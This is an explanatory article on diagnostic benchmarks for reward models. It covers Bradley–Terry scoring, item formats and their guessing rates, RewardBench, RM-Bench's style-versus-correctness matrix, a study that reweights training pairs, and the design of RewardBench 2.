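# Diagnostic benchmarks for reward models and what mixed-format preference tests reveal

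## What reward models are and what forms a preference test item can take

A reward model estimates how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of large language models build reward models because no formula can measure many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as clarity or tact, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. The developers collect these comparisons, train the reward model on them, and then use its output in place of human judgement. Because the reward model is an imperfect substitute, researchers have built test sets of prompts with two or more responses, where they already know which response is better. A diagnostic benchmark is a test set of this kind whose items show which qualities a reward model rewards, and so where it goes wrong.

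Reward models have their best-known use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model in training, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the form given in Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on training language models after their initial pretraining, the policy maximises

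average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL term measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized.

Best-of-N sampling is simpler than RLHF. The language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, so a scoring mistake leads to only one bad answer, whereas in RLHF the same mistake, repeated over many prompts, trains the model to keep giving bad answers of that kind.

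### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, which becomes the "chosen" response, while the other becomes the "rejected" one. To turn such picks into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has reward a and response B has reward b, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A as

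P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has a reward of 1.0, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that a judge will pick A about 73% of the time.

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible. As Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives it, this amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

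−log σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected)

If the annotator chose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. When the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. Each training step pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's, and the push weakens as the chosen response's lead grows.

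The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 yield the same 73% and the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0, so no amount of comparison data can show which pair is right. Statisticians say that the scores are identified only up to a constant. Choosing definite numbers therefore requires a convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses a common one, which makes all the scores sum to zero.

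Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model's training loss would not change if every response to one prompt gained five points and every response to another lost three. A score of 4 on a tax question and a score of 2 on a poem therefore do not show that the tax answer is better. This affects practices that compare scores between prompts, such as keeping the highest-scoring answers from a large pool of prompts as training data. It does not affect best-of-N sampling or RLHF, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt favours none of them.

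Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that the order of a reward model's scores is enough for choosing among outputs, because any transformation that keeps the ranking leaves the choice the same. That holds for best-of-N sampling. In RLHF with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty coefficient β. Most test items check only the order of the scores.

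Sun and colleagues also describe how much language-model data differ from the data the Bradley-Terry formula was made for. The formula suits competitors that meet many times, such as sports teams. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but a preference dataset often has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response is compared with just one other, once. A reward model works around this shortage by predicting the score from the text, which also lets it score responses that nobody has compared. However, it may learn to favor any feature of the text that happened to go with winning, such as length.

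The formula extends to more than two responses through the Plackett–Luce model, which Lambert presents as the general case. The probability that a response ranks first is its exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all the responses. A response with reward 2.0 has about a 48% chance of ranking first against three responses with reward 1.0, down from 73% against one. These probabilities are predictions about noisy human judges, whereas a benchmark would count the reward model as correct in both cases because 2.0 is the highest score.

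### Scalar and generative models, and three ways of judging

A scalar reward model gives each response a number without access to the alternatives. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into that number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls such models "discriminative".

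A generative reward model, or LLM judge, is a language model that writes out its verdict, which a program then extracts from the text. Developers can train a model for this purpose or prompt an existing one. One widely copied prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, instructs the model to compare two answers, explain its reasoning briefly, and finish with a code for "A is better", "B is better" or "tie".

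Judging methods also differ in how many responses the model takes in at once:

- **Pointwise** judging covers one response at a time. A scalar reward model always works this way. An LLM judge can do so too, by rating each response on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) obtains a ranking by sorting those ratings.
- **Pairwise** judging takes in two responses and returns the better one.
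- **Listwise** judging takes in the whole set and returns a ranking or a winner.

The choice of format affects the number of model calls and the errors that can arise. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), judging n responses takes a number of calls proportional to n in the pointwise format, up to the order of n² in the pairwise format, and one in the listwise format. For four responses, that means four calls, six comparisons, or one call. According to *EvoRS* (2026), pairwise judging is often more stable than absolute scoring when the candidates differ subtly, but it is sensitive to which response comes first. A common remedy is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a response wins only if both runs favour it, and a disagreement counts as a tie.

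### Item formats and guessing rates

A preference item is a test question made up of a prompt, two or more responses, and a label marking which response is better. The item format is how the question is put to the model. The table gives an invented example of each format and its guessing rate, which is the share of items a model would pass if its scores or choices were random.

| Item format | Invented item | The model passes if | Guessing rate |
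|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | "Which planet is nearest the Sun?" Chosen: "Mercury." Rejected: "Venus." | the chosen response scores higher | 1/2 |
| Best-of-N (here N = 4) | "Write a sentence about rain without the letter e." Chosen: "Rain falls on my roof all night." Rejected: "The rain fell all night." / "Rain keeps the garden green." / "We heard rain on the roof." | the chosen response scores above all three others | 1/N, here 1/4 |
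| Ties | "Name a prime number between 10 and 20." Right: 11, 13, 17, 19. Wrong: 12, 15. | every right answer scores above every wrong one | 1/15 for this item |
| Rating, 1 to 10 | "Explain a mortgage to a ten-year-old." Chosen: "A loan for a house that you pay back bit by bit." Rejected: "A lien securing a debt on real property." | the chosen response, rated separately, gets the higher rating | 45%, or 50% if equal ratings earn half a point |
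| Multiple choice | "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" (A) oxygen (B) carbon dioxide (C) nitrogen (D) helium | it picks B | 1/4 |
| Pair differing in one feature | "How many days are in a leap year?" Chosen: "366." Rejected: "I'm not sure, but I think it's 366." | the direct answer scores higher | 1/2 |

Best-of-N items are stricter than pairs because a single ranking error fails the whole item, as *RMGAP* (2026) notes of its own version. A scalar model that scores responses at random passes a set of four one time in four, since each response is equally likely to score highest. The rate would be one in eight if the chosen response's three comparisons were independent, but all three use the same score for that response.

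The guessing rate therefore depends on how the model judges as well as on the item. An LLM judge that handles the same set of four as three separate pairwise comparisons, flipping a coin each time, passes 1/8 of the items. Under the rule in *Open Rubric System*, where the chosen response must beat every rival in both orders, the coin-flipper has a 1/4 chance of passing each comparison and a 1/64 chance of passing the item. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built mainly on sets of four, tested generative models both by having them pick the best of four and by having them rate each response separately, and reported each model's better result.

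Ties items come from the same benchmark, where the standard example is "Name a color of the rainbow". If k right and m wrong answers are ranked at random, the chance that all the right ones rank above all the wrong ones is k! × m! / (k + m)!. Four right and two wrong answers give 1/15, and one right and three wrong give 1/4, the same as an ordinary set of four. Malik and colleagues also score whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. If 11 and 19 are both right, a model that scores 11 far above 19 has an arbitrary preference, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to answer 11 every time.

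Ratings on a coarse scale can tie. Two random integer ratings from 1 to 10 are equal 10% of the time, so the preferred response gets a strictly higher rating only 45% of the time, and the tester has to decide how to score ties. Scalar scores rarely tie because they have many decimal places.

Multiple-choice items have the same guessing rate as sets of four, but their options are bare answers to a factual question, without the variation in tone, length and layout of full responses. A scalar reward model cannot output a letter, so a tester has to score each option as if it were a response and compare the scores.

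Models can also score below the guessing rate. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) set the chance level at 1/2 or 1/4, depending on format, in the first stage of their statistical analysis. They let it vary in the second stage because a wrong answer that systematically attracts models can push their success rate below chance. Such items are the interesting ones for a diagnostic test, because a model that scores 20% on pairs is following a wrong rule rather than guessing.

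### Single-format and mixed-format tests

A single-format test uses one item format. A mixed-format test uses two or more, either by design or because someone pools several tests. *RewardBench 2* and *RMB* (2024) are mixed by design. *RewardBench 2* has five domains of four-response items and a sixth of ties items, and *RMB* has a pairwise test and a best-of-N test. Land and Bikel pooled pairs and sets of four from reward model benchmarks with four-way multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. In any such mixture, the same percentage can reflect different levels of skill, because 60% is ten points above guessing on pairs but thirty-five points above guessing on sets of four.

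The term "mixed-format" comes from educational testing, where it has a narrower meaning. In *Equating of Mixed-Format Tests in Large-Scale Assessments* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2008), it means an exam that has both multiple-choice questions and questions that candidates answer by writing a response. None of the item formats in the table is the second kind, since the model always judges responses supplied to it.

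"Format" has another meaning in the literature on reward models. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) uses "format bias" to mean a preference for lists, links, bold text and emojis in the responses themselves. This is a form of style bias, a preference for length, layout or tone that holds even when the content is worse. A test made only of pairs can measure format bias.

### What makes a test diagnostic

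A reward model combines many factors into one number. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among these factors, along with the annotator's psychology and culture. If a model disagrees with a human vote between two long chat answers, the disagreement could stem from any of the dozens of differences between them.

A diagnostic item narrows down the possible reasons for a model's ranking. In the leap-year pair, both answers are correct and give the same number, so a model that ranks the hedged one higher is responding to the hedge. In the rain item, the chosen sentence is no better written than its rivals, and a model that ranks it below any of them has given the instruction too little weight. Makers of such items have to check that the responses don't differ in any other way. Malik and colleagues manually checked each item in *RewardBench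 2* that tests obedience to precise instructions, to make sure that following the constraint had not made the answer worse in some other way.

A test can also isolate a bias by comparing results between items. To test for length bias, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses school mathematics questions with three responses each: a concise correct answer, a wrong answer, and a wordier version of the correct one. A model without the bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy, so the test measures the gap between the two pass rates. Random guessing also gives a gap of zero, with a 50% pass rate on each version, so a small gap is a good sign only if the model scores well above chance.

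For hedging, Fein and colleagues say that a model capable of the task should rank the direct correct answer first, then the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer, and finally the direct wrong answer. A random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching this order. Ranking the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one shows a preference for confident answers, while ranking a wrong answer first may only show that the model cannot solve the problem.

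### Where the labels come from

Every item needs an official answer, and benchmark makers get it from four main sources.

Some preference test items come from human votes, in which people compare two responses and pick one. The benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) takes some of its data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. The voting form affects the result. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has "tie" in the middle with an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that makes voters favor one response. Developers who train on such votes mostly reduce them to chosen and rejected, which discards the strength of each preference.

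Some items use questions with verifiable answers, and the correct response is the chosen one. Another part of PPE takes such questions from existing exams in science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. For some instructions, such as writing entirely in lower case, a short program can check whether the response complies.

Under a construction rule, a benchmark's makers deliberately produce the worse response and label it by how they made it. For the "Focus" domain of *RewardBench 2*, a language model slightly altered each prompt, and responses to the altered prompts served as the rejected, off-topic responses. Malik and colleagues verified this method as a whole but did not check every item.

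Some benchmarks, including *RMB*, use a language model to judge which response is better. For the factuality items in *RewardBench 2*, two language models judged each response independently, and the response received a label only if they agreed.

Any of the four sources can produce a mislabel, an item whose official answer is wrong. The source also determines what a passing score means. Doing well on human votes shows that a model agrees with the taste of a particular crowd, while doing well on an LLM judge's labels shows only that it agrees with another model. A single benchmark often combines several sources. The mathematics items in *RewardBench 2*, for example, started from a majority vote among sampled solutions, which Malik and colleagues then checked one by one by hand.

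## RewardBench and RM-Bench: tests made only of response pairs

RewardBench was the first widely used test of reward models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released it with a public leaderboard in March 2024, and the launch announcement, Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), calls it the first of its kind. Until then, developers mostly checked reward models on held-out pairs from older preference datasets. Annotators often disagree about such pairs, and *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024) puts the highest achievable accuracy on them at 60 to 70%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, who wrote that paper, built RewardBench mainly from pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug or a factual error, so that a good reward model could in principle judge every pair correctly.

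### How RewardBench works

The benchmark has 2,985 items, each a trio of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. They fall into four sections.

| Section | Items | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | from a strong chat model, or highly rated | from a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | follows the instruction | misses it, often by answering a similar prompt |
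| Safety | 740 | refuses a harmful request (490 items) or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming (250) | answers the harmful request, or refuses the harmless one |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct code (984) or a correct mathematics solution (447) | code with a bug, or a wrong solution |

The Chat pairs come from the chat model evaluations AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and many have a wide gap in quality. In the easiest hundred, an answer from GPT-4 Turbo is paired with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Chat Hard has 37 MT-Bench pairs with close ratings, and its other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, a set designed to test whether LLM judges detect when an answer doesn't follow the instruction. In Reasoning, the correct and faulty programs often differ by only one or two tokens. Lambert and colleagues also tried to keep the chosen responses no longer than the rejected ones, so that preferring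 longer responses would not help a model.

The score for a section is the share of items passed, except that in Reasoning the mathematics items get extra weight so that they count as much as the code. The overall score in the original paper averages the four sections with a fifth, made of about 17,200 pairs from older test sets, which counts half. For the best open model in the paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, that gives

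(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

Chat and Reasoning have equal weight despite their different sizes, so one chat pair affects the overall score about as much as four reasoning pairs.

### Early findings on refusals, reasoning and instructions

Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 models, including chat models trained by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. Testers can still compute a reward from a DPO model by measuring how much more probable a response is under it than under the starting model. The reward formula also contains a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt.

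The safety results show why a test needs both pairs where the refusal is the better response and pairs where the helpful answer is. ArmoRM and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat each preferred the refusal for 93% of the dangerous requests. On harmless requests with alarming words, ArmoRM preferred the helpful answer 87% of the time and Qwen only 42%, so Qwen's good result on dangerous requests came partly from a general preference for refusals. UltraRM-13B erred the other way, preferring the helpful answer for 95% of the harmless requests but the refusal for only 18% of the dangerous ones. A model that always preferred refusals would pass 490 of the 740 safety items, or 66%.

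Reasoning scores ran from 35% to 97%, with models spread over the whole range. Guessing would score 50%, so the weakest models were rewarding some feature that was more common in the wrong answers.

Chat Hard exposed a similar problem with instructions. Starling-RM-34B, which led the leaderboard at launch, passed 91% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but only 31% of the 134 "neighbor" pairs, where the rejected response answers a closely related prompt. Random guessing on 134 pairs would score between about 42% and 58% in 19 tests out of 20, so the 31% is evidence that the model applied a wrong rule. Its 48% on the 46 hand-written pairs is not evidence of one, because guessing could easily produce that score.

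### What happened as scores rose

By 2025 the best scores on RewardBench left little room for improvement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reported 97.8% for a model with 8 billion parameters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a human preference dataset, calls the benchmark "no longer relevant" for top models, partly because of these scores and partly because of flaws in the items. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen response puts its final answer in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer", so a model could pass by recognising the layout without checking any mathematics. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for some Chat Hard items, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

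Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer measures. Scores on the different tests tended to rise together, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other measures did not consistently improve. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the top of the leaderboard included fewer independent successes than it seemed to. One of the leaders, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 95.1 on RewardBench and 76.5 on its successor, RewardBench 2.

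Researchers still use the original RewardBench to compare results with earlier work. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) includes it because it is popular, while acknowledging both the near-saturation and the boxed answers. A low score still indicates a problem, but a difference between 95 and 97 is little help in choosing a model.

### RM-Bench: errors in three styles

When a strong model writes the chosen response and a weak one the rejected response, a reward model can pass the test by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this in most items by having GPT-4o write both responses. The paper's opening example asks about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the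 incorrect one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect answer raised its score to 4.66.

RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then, guided by 23 worked examples, inserted an error into each answer. Human annotators checked both versions and dropped the prompt if either failed the check. For mathematics and code, Liu, Yao and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o solutions to each problem, checked them against known answers or with test programs, and kept one correct solution and one incorrect one. The safety section has 157 harmless requests and 284 harmful ones. The rejected response is a needless refusal for the harmless requests and a harmful response written by an uncensored model for the harmful ones.

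Each response then appears in three styles. GPT-4o normally writes a detailed answer with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. Liu, Yao and colleagues had it remove the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, then summarize that version into a short one. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three incorrect responses, which make nine possible pairs. The paper's data table lists 1,327 prompts, enough for 11,943 comparisons. The table lists 129 chat prompts but the text gives 183, and the published chat percentages fit 183.

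### From nine cells to three scores

The nine comparisons form a 3×3 matrix, with a row for each style of the correct response and a column for each style of the incorrect one. Each cell shows the percentage of prompts for which the correct response scored higher. The matrix below is an invented example for a model that tends to give longer answers higher scores.

| Correct response | vs. short incorrect | vs. detailed incorrect | vs. detailed incorrect with Markdown |
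|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72 | 38 | 25 |
| Detailed | 91 | 70 | 57 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 95 | 81 | 71 |

- **Easy** averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response has the richer style: (91 + 95 + 81) / 3 = 89%.
- **Normal** averages the diagonal, where the styles match: (72 + 70 + 71) / 3 = 71%.
- **Hard** averages the three cells above the diagonal, where the incorrect response has the richer style: (38 + 25 + 57) / 3 = 40%.

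The normal score of 71% shows that the model can often distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when style doesn't favor either. Its hard score is below the 50% expected from guessing because it often prefers the longer answer even when that answer is wrong. The 49-point gap between the easy and hard scores measures how much style affects the model's preferences. A model that preferred short, plain answers would score higher on hard than on easy.

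The average of the three scores, 66.7%, doesn't show any of this. A model that ranked responses by style and used correctness only to break ties would score 100% on easy, 100% on normal and 0% on hard, which also averages 66.7%. A model that judged by style alone and guessed when styles matched would score 100%, 50% and 0%, which averages 50%, the same as random guessing.

The difference in length between the styles depends on the domain. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the short version and 351 in the detailed one, while correct code answers average 503 and 628. Pairs on the diagonal aren't perfectly matched in length either, since detailed incorrect chat answers average 406 tokens, 55 more than the correct ones. A preference for length can therefore also slightly lower the normal chat score.

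### The original results

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 models. The table shows four of them, with the domain scores averaged over all nine cells.

| Model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
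| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (DPO) | 64.8 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 78.6 | 52.3 | 49.6 | 78.9 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 52.2 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 56.5 |

The Skywork model had the highest average, but its overall hard score was below 50%. Its hard scores were 34% in chat, 28% in mathematics and 31% in code, so in these domains it usually scored a wrong answer in a richer style higher than a right answer in a plainer one. Because the four domains count equally, the overall hard score implies a score of about 93% in safety. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions differ so much in content that added length rarely changes which one scores higher.

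The Tülu model comes close to judging by style alone. It got 87% on easy, 54% on normal and 15.5% on hard. SOLAR did better on hard than on easy, so it tended to prefer the shorter or plainer answer. Its 69.4% on hard is the highest in the table, but that doesn't make it the best judge of content, because Skywork and Nemotron both scored higher on normal.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also compared DPO models with ordinary reward models trained on the same preference data. The DPO models scored higher on all four datasets, for example 57.5% against 52.2% on the Chatbot Arena votes. But without the starting model's probabilities, the DPO score on that dataset fell to 47.8%.

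### Progress on the hard items

Training data can greatly change how much style affects a reward model's preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* compares two reward models built on the same base, one trained on English preference data and the other on multilingual data. Both preferred a short correct answer to a short incorrect one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was detailed, the English model preferred the correct answer 59.8% of the time and the multilingual model 78.3%. Adding Markdown to the detailed incorrect answer lowered these rates to 54.9% and 76.7%. Length therefore caused most of the decline, and Markdown caused a small further drop.

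Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported that their 8-billion-parameter model, which reached 97.8% on RewardBench, scored 97.6% on RM-Bench's easy setting, 96.9% on normal and 93.5% on hard. They had trained it on 26 million pairs selected with human and AI checks, plus further pairs whose labels they had reversed. The best average score on RM-Bench thus rose from 70% to 96% in less than a year, leaving the best models little room to improve.

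An RM-Bench score can still expose a weak method. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 50.8% on RM-Bench for a judge based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The 95% interval runs from 48.7% to 52.9%, so the result is compatible with guessing. A judge that always follows style could also average near 50%, and only the easy and hard scores would distinguish it from a judge that guesses.

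### Removing the bias by reweighting training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used RM-Bench to decide how to retrain a reward model. The original model was built on Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork-Reward-Preference collection. It scored 87.6% on easy, 70.6% on normal and 42.4% on hard. Their method, patterning, keeps the training pairs but changes how much each one counts.

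To find the new weights, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model. For every training pair they then checked whether the copies that did better on that pair also did better on the easy, normal or hard items of RM-Bench. If so, giving the pair more weight should improve the model on those items. They call this estimated effect the pair's susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the RM-Bench items, loss on the pair − average training loss)

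The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss used in ordinary reward model training, and the covariance is across the sampled copies. A negative susceptibility means giving the pair more weight should reduce the loss on those benchmark items.

Wang and colleagues then set a target of higher loss on easy items and lower loss on normal and hard ones, in the proportions +2, −1 and −2. They solved for the smallest change in the training pairs' weights that should produce it, assuming that effects add linearly. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the pairs whose weights came out negative, about 5% of the total. Finally, they trained a new reward model from the same starting point on the reweighted pairs. The table gives accuracy before and after, averaged over five training runs.

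| RM-Bench domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Math | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety: harmful requests | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety: harmless requests | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

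Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so the overall average barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. Normal accuracy stayed flat, which shows that the model became less dependent on style without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In chat, easy and hard accuracy ended up almost equal, but both stayed below normal accuracy. This suggests that style still affected individual comparisons, with opposite effects that now cancelled out. Code accuracy did not change. The model was already close to guessing on code answers of matched style, and the new weights did not help it choose between them.

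The worst side effect was on harmless requests, where easy accuracy fell by 44 points. The correct response to these requests is a full answer and the incorrect one is a refusal, so a model that has learned to penalize length can prefer the refusal. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. This reduction explains most of the drop. When the researchers set the weights back to 1 and retrained, easy accuracy on harmless requests fell by 13 points instead of 44, while the overall gain on hard items stayed at about 14 points.

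A finer target, with separate goals for each domain and difficulty, avoided most of that damage from the start. It raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points and the overall average by 1.7, but it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The simpler target's weights also raised hard accuracy on other sizes of Gemma 2, by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. On Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different model family, the gain was only 2.8 points.

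*SteerRM* (2026) describes an approach that uses less compute and needs no retraining. It finds features inside the reward model that respond to formatting and suppresses them during scoring. Its largest gain in hard accuracy in the main experiments was 10.3 points, on a different reward model. For Patterning, calculating susceptibilities alone took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they used RM-Bench both to set their target and to measure their success, and that they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither test is a fully independent check.

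### Strengths and limits of pairs

Response pairs are easy to make and take little compute to run. A tester needs only one flawed response for each good one, and existing collections of buggy code or wrong solutions can supply it. RM-Bench compares every style of the good response with every style of the flawed one, so a scalar reward model can settle nine comparisons by scoring six responses once each. An LLM judge that compares two answers at a time needs nine calls, or eighteen if the tester also swaps the order.

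Labelling is simple too, because an annotator only has to confirm that one response is right and the other wrong. Making a pair with a subtle but definite error still takes work. Liu, Yao and colleagues kept 183 of 519 candidate chat prompts after their checks. Land and Bikel later audited the finished benchmark and found wrong labels.

Most reward models are also trained on pairs, so a developer can compute the training loss directly on a test pair, as Wang and colleagues did with RM-Bench, and see whether a change in training lowers it.

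A pair shows which of two responses a reward model ranks higher. When a benchmark crosses content with style, as RM-Bench does, the rankings also show how strongly style competes with correctness, but only for the styles the designers varied. For example, Liu, Yao and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly favoured code without any explanation, a bias that RM-Bench's matrix does not measure.

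Accuracy on pairs ignores the size of a preference. In the Schrödinger example, the reward model passed the first comparison by scoring the correct answer just 0.01 points higher. Adding the extra clause to the wrong answer would raise its score by 0.19, so training on these scores would encourage a policy to pad its answers far more than to correct them. A tester could also record the gap, but reward models use different scales, and a single pair provides no standard for what counts as a large gap.

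An ordinary pair also cannot test whether a model is indifferent between two equally good answers. A label that calls one of them better is wrong, and a model with no preference cannot pass. RM-Bench contains three correct versions of each answer, but the official scoring never compares them with one another.

Pair accuracy also doesn't determine which response a reward model would score highest among many. Suppose one model scores the three correct responses to an RM-Bench prompt 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3 and the three incorrect ones 0, 1 and 2. Another scores the correct responses 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the incorrect ones 0, 0.1 and 5. Both models score the correct response higher in six of the nine pairs, but the first gives its highest score to a correct response and the second to an incorrect one.

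## RewardBench 2: choosing among four responses, and questions with several right answers

RewardBench 2, which Ai2 released in 2025 as the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so it has three wrong choices instead of the one it would have in a pair. In the sixth, Ties, prompts can have many right answers, and the result also depends on how far apart the model scores them. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so Ties, with 102 prompts, counts as much as Focus, with 495.

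Kim, Kang and colleagues had already set one right answer against several wrong ones in RewardMATH, which they introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). But RewardMATH covers only mathematics and doesn't use new prompts.

### Why four responses and new prompts

Lowering the guessing rate from 50% to 25% widens the gap in scores between a model that guesses and one that judges well. This matters most in the hardest domains. On the 160 prompts that test precise instruction following, guessing would score between about 18% and 32% in 19 tests out of 20. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of the stronger models of 2025, scored 37%, so it had some skill. A model that knew the answer to one prompt in six and guessed on the rest would get about that score. On 160 pairs, the same model would score about 58%, which is at the edge of the range expected from guessing.

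Malik and colleagues also wanted prompts that did not come from existing evaluations. Developers use reward model benchmarks to predict how well a language model will perform when the reward model is used to train it or pick its answers, and they usually measure that performance with standard exams. If the benchmark takes its prompts from the same exams, as part of PPE does, a reward model trained on those questions can look good on both. Agreement between the two results is then weak evidence of how well the reward model will work on new questions.

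About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are questions that people typed into chatbots. Most of these are unreleased questions from WildChat, which collects conversations with users' consent. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty widely used evaluations to rule out overlap. They started with about 3,000 prompts and discarded more than a third of them during manual checks and filtering.

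### How the six domains work

| Domain | Prompts | Example | Wrong responses | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | How do Test and one-day cricket differ? | contain factual errors, often deep in the text | agreement between two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | What is the root meaning of "politics"? End every sentence with an emoji. | break the added instruction | a program, then a manual check |
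| Math | 183 | What kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°? | call it obtuse | majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | How do I build a homemade tattoo gun? | give the instructions | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | What were the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945? | answer a related question, such as the environmental effects | construction rule |
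| Ties | 102 | Name a color of the rainbow. | name something else | manual check |

For Factuality, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers and answers from models instructed to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. Reward models detected the requested errors more easily than natural ones, but there were too few natural errors to fill the domain, so it contains both kinds. Its score may therefore overstate how well a reward model catches the mistakes that language models make unprompted.

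In precise instruction following, there is no rule for deciding whether a poor answer that obeys the instruction is better than an excellent one that ignores it. Malik and colleagues therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model, so that their general quality would be similar. They also removed instructions that ruined the answer, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

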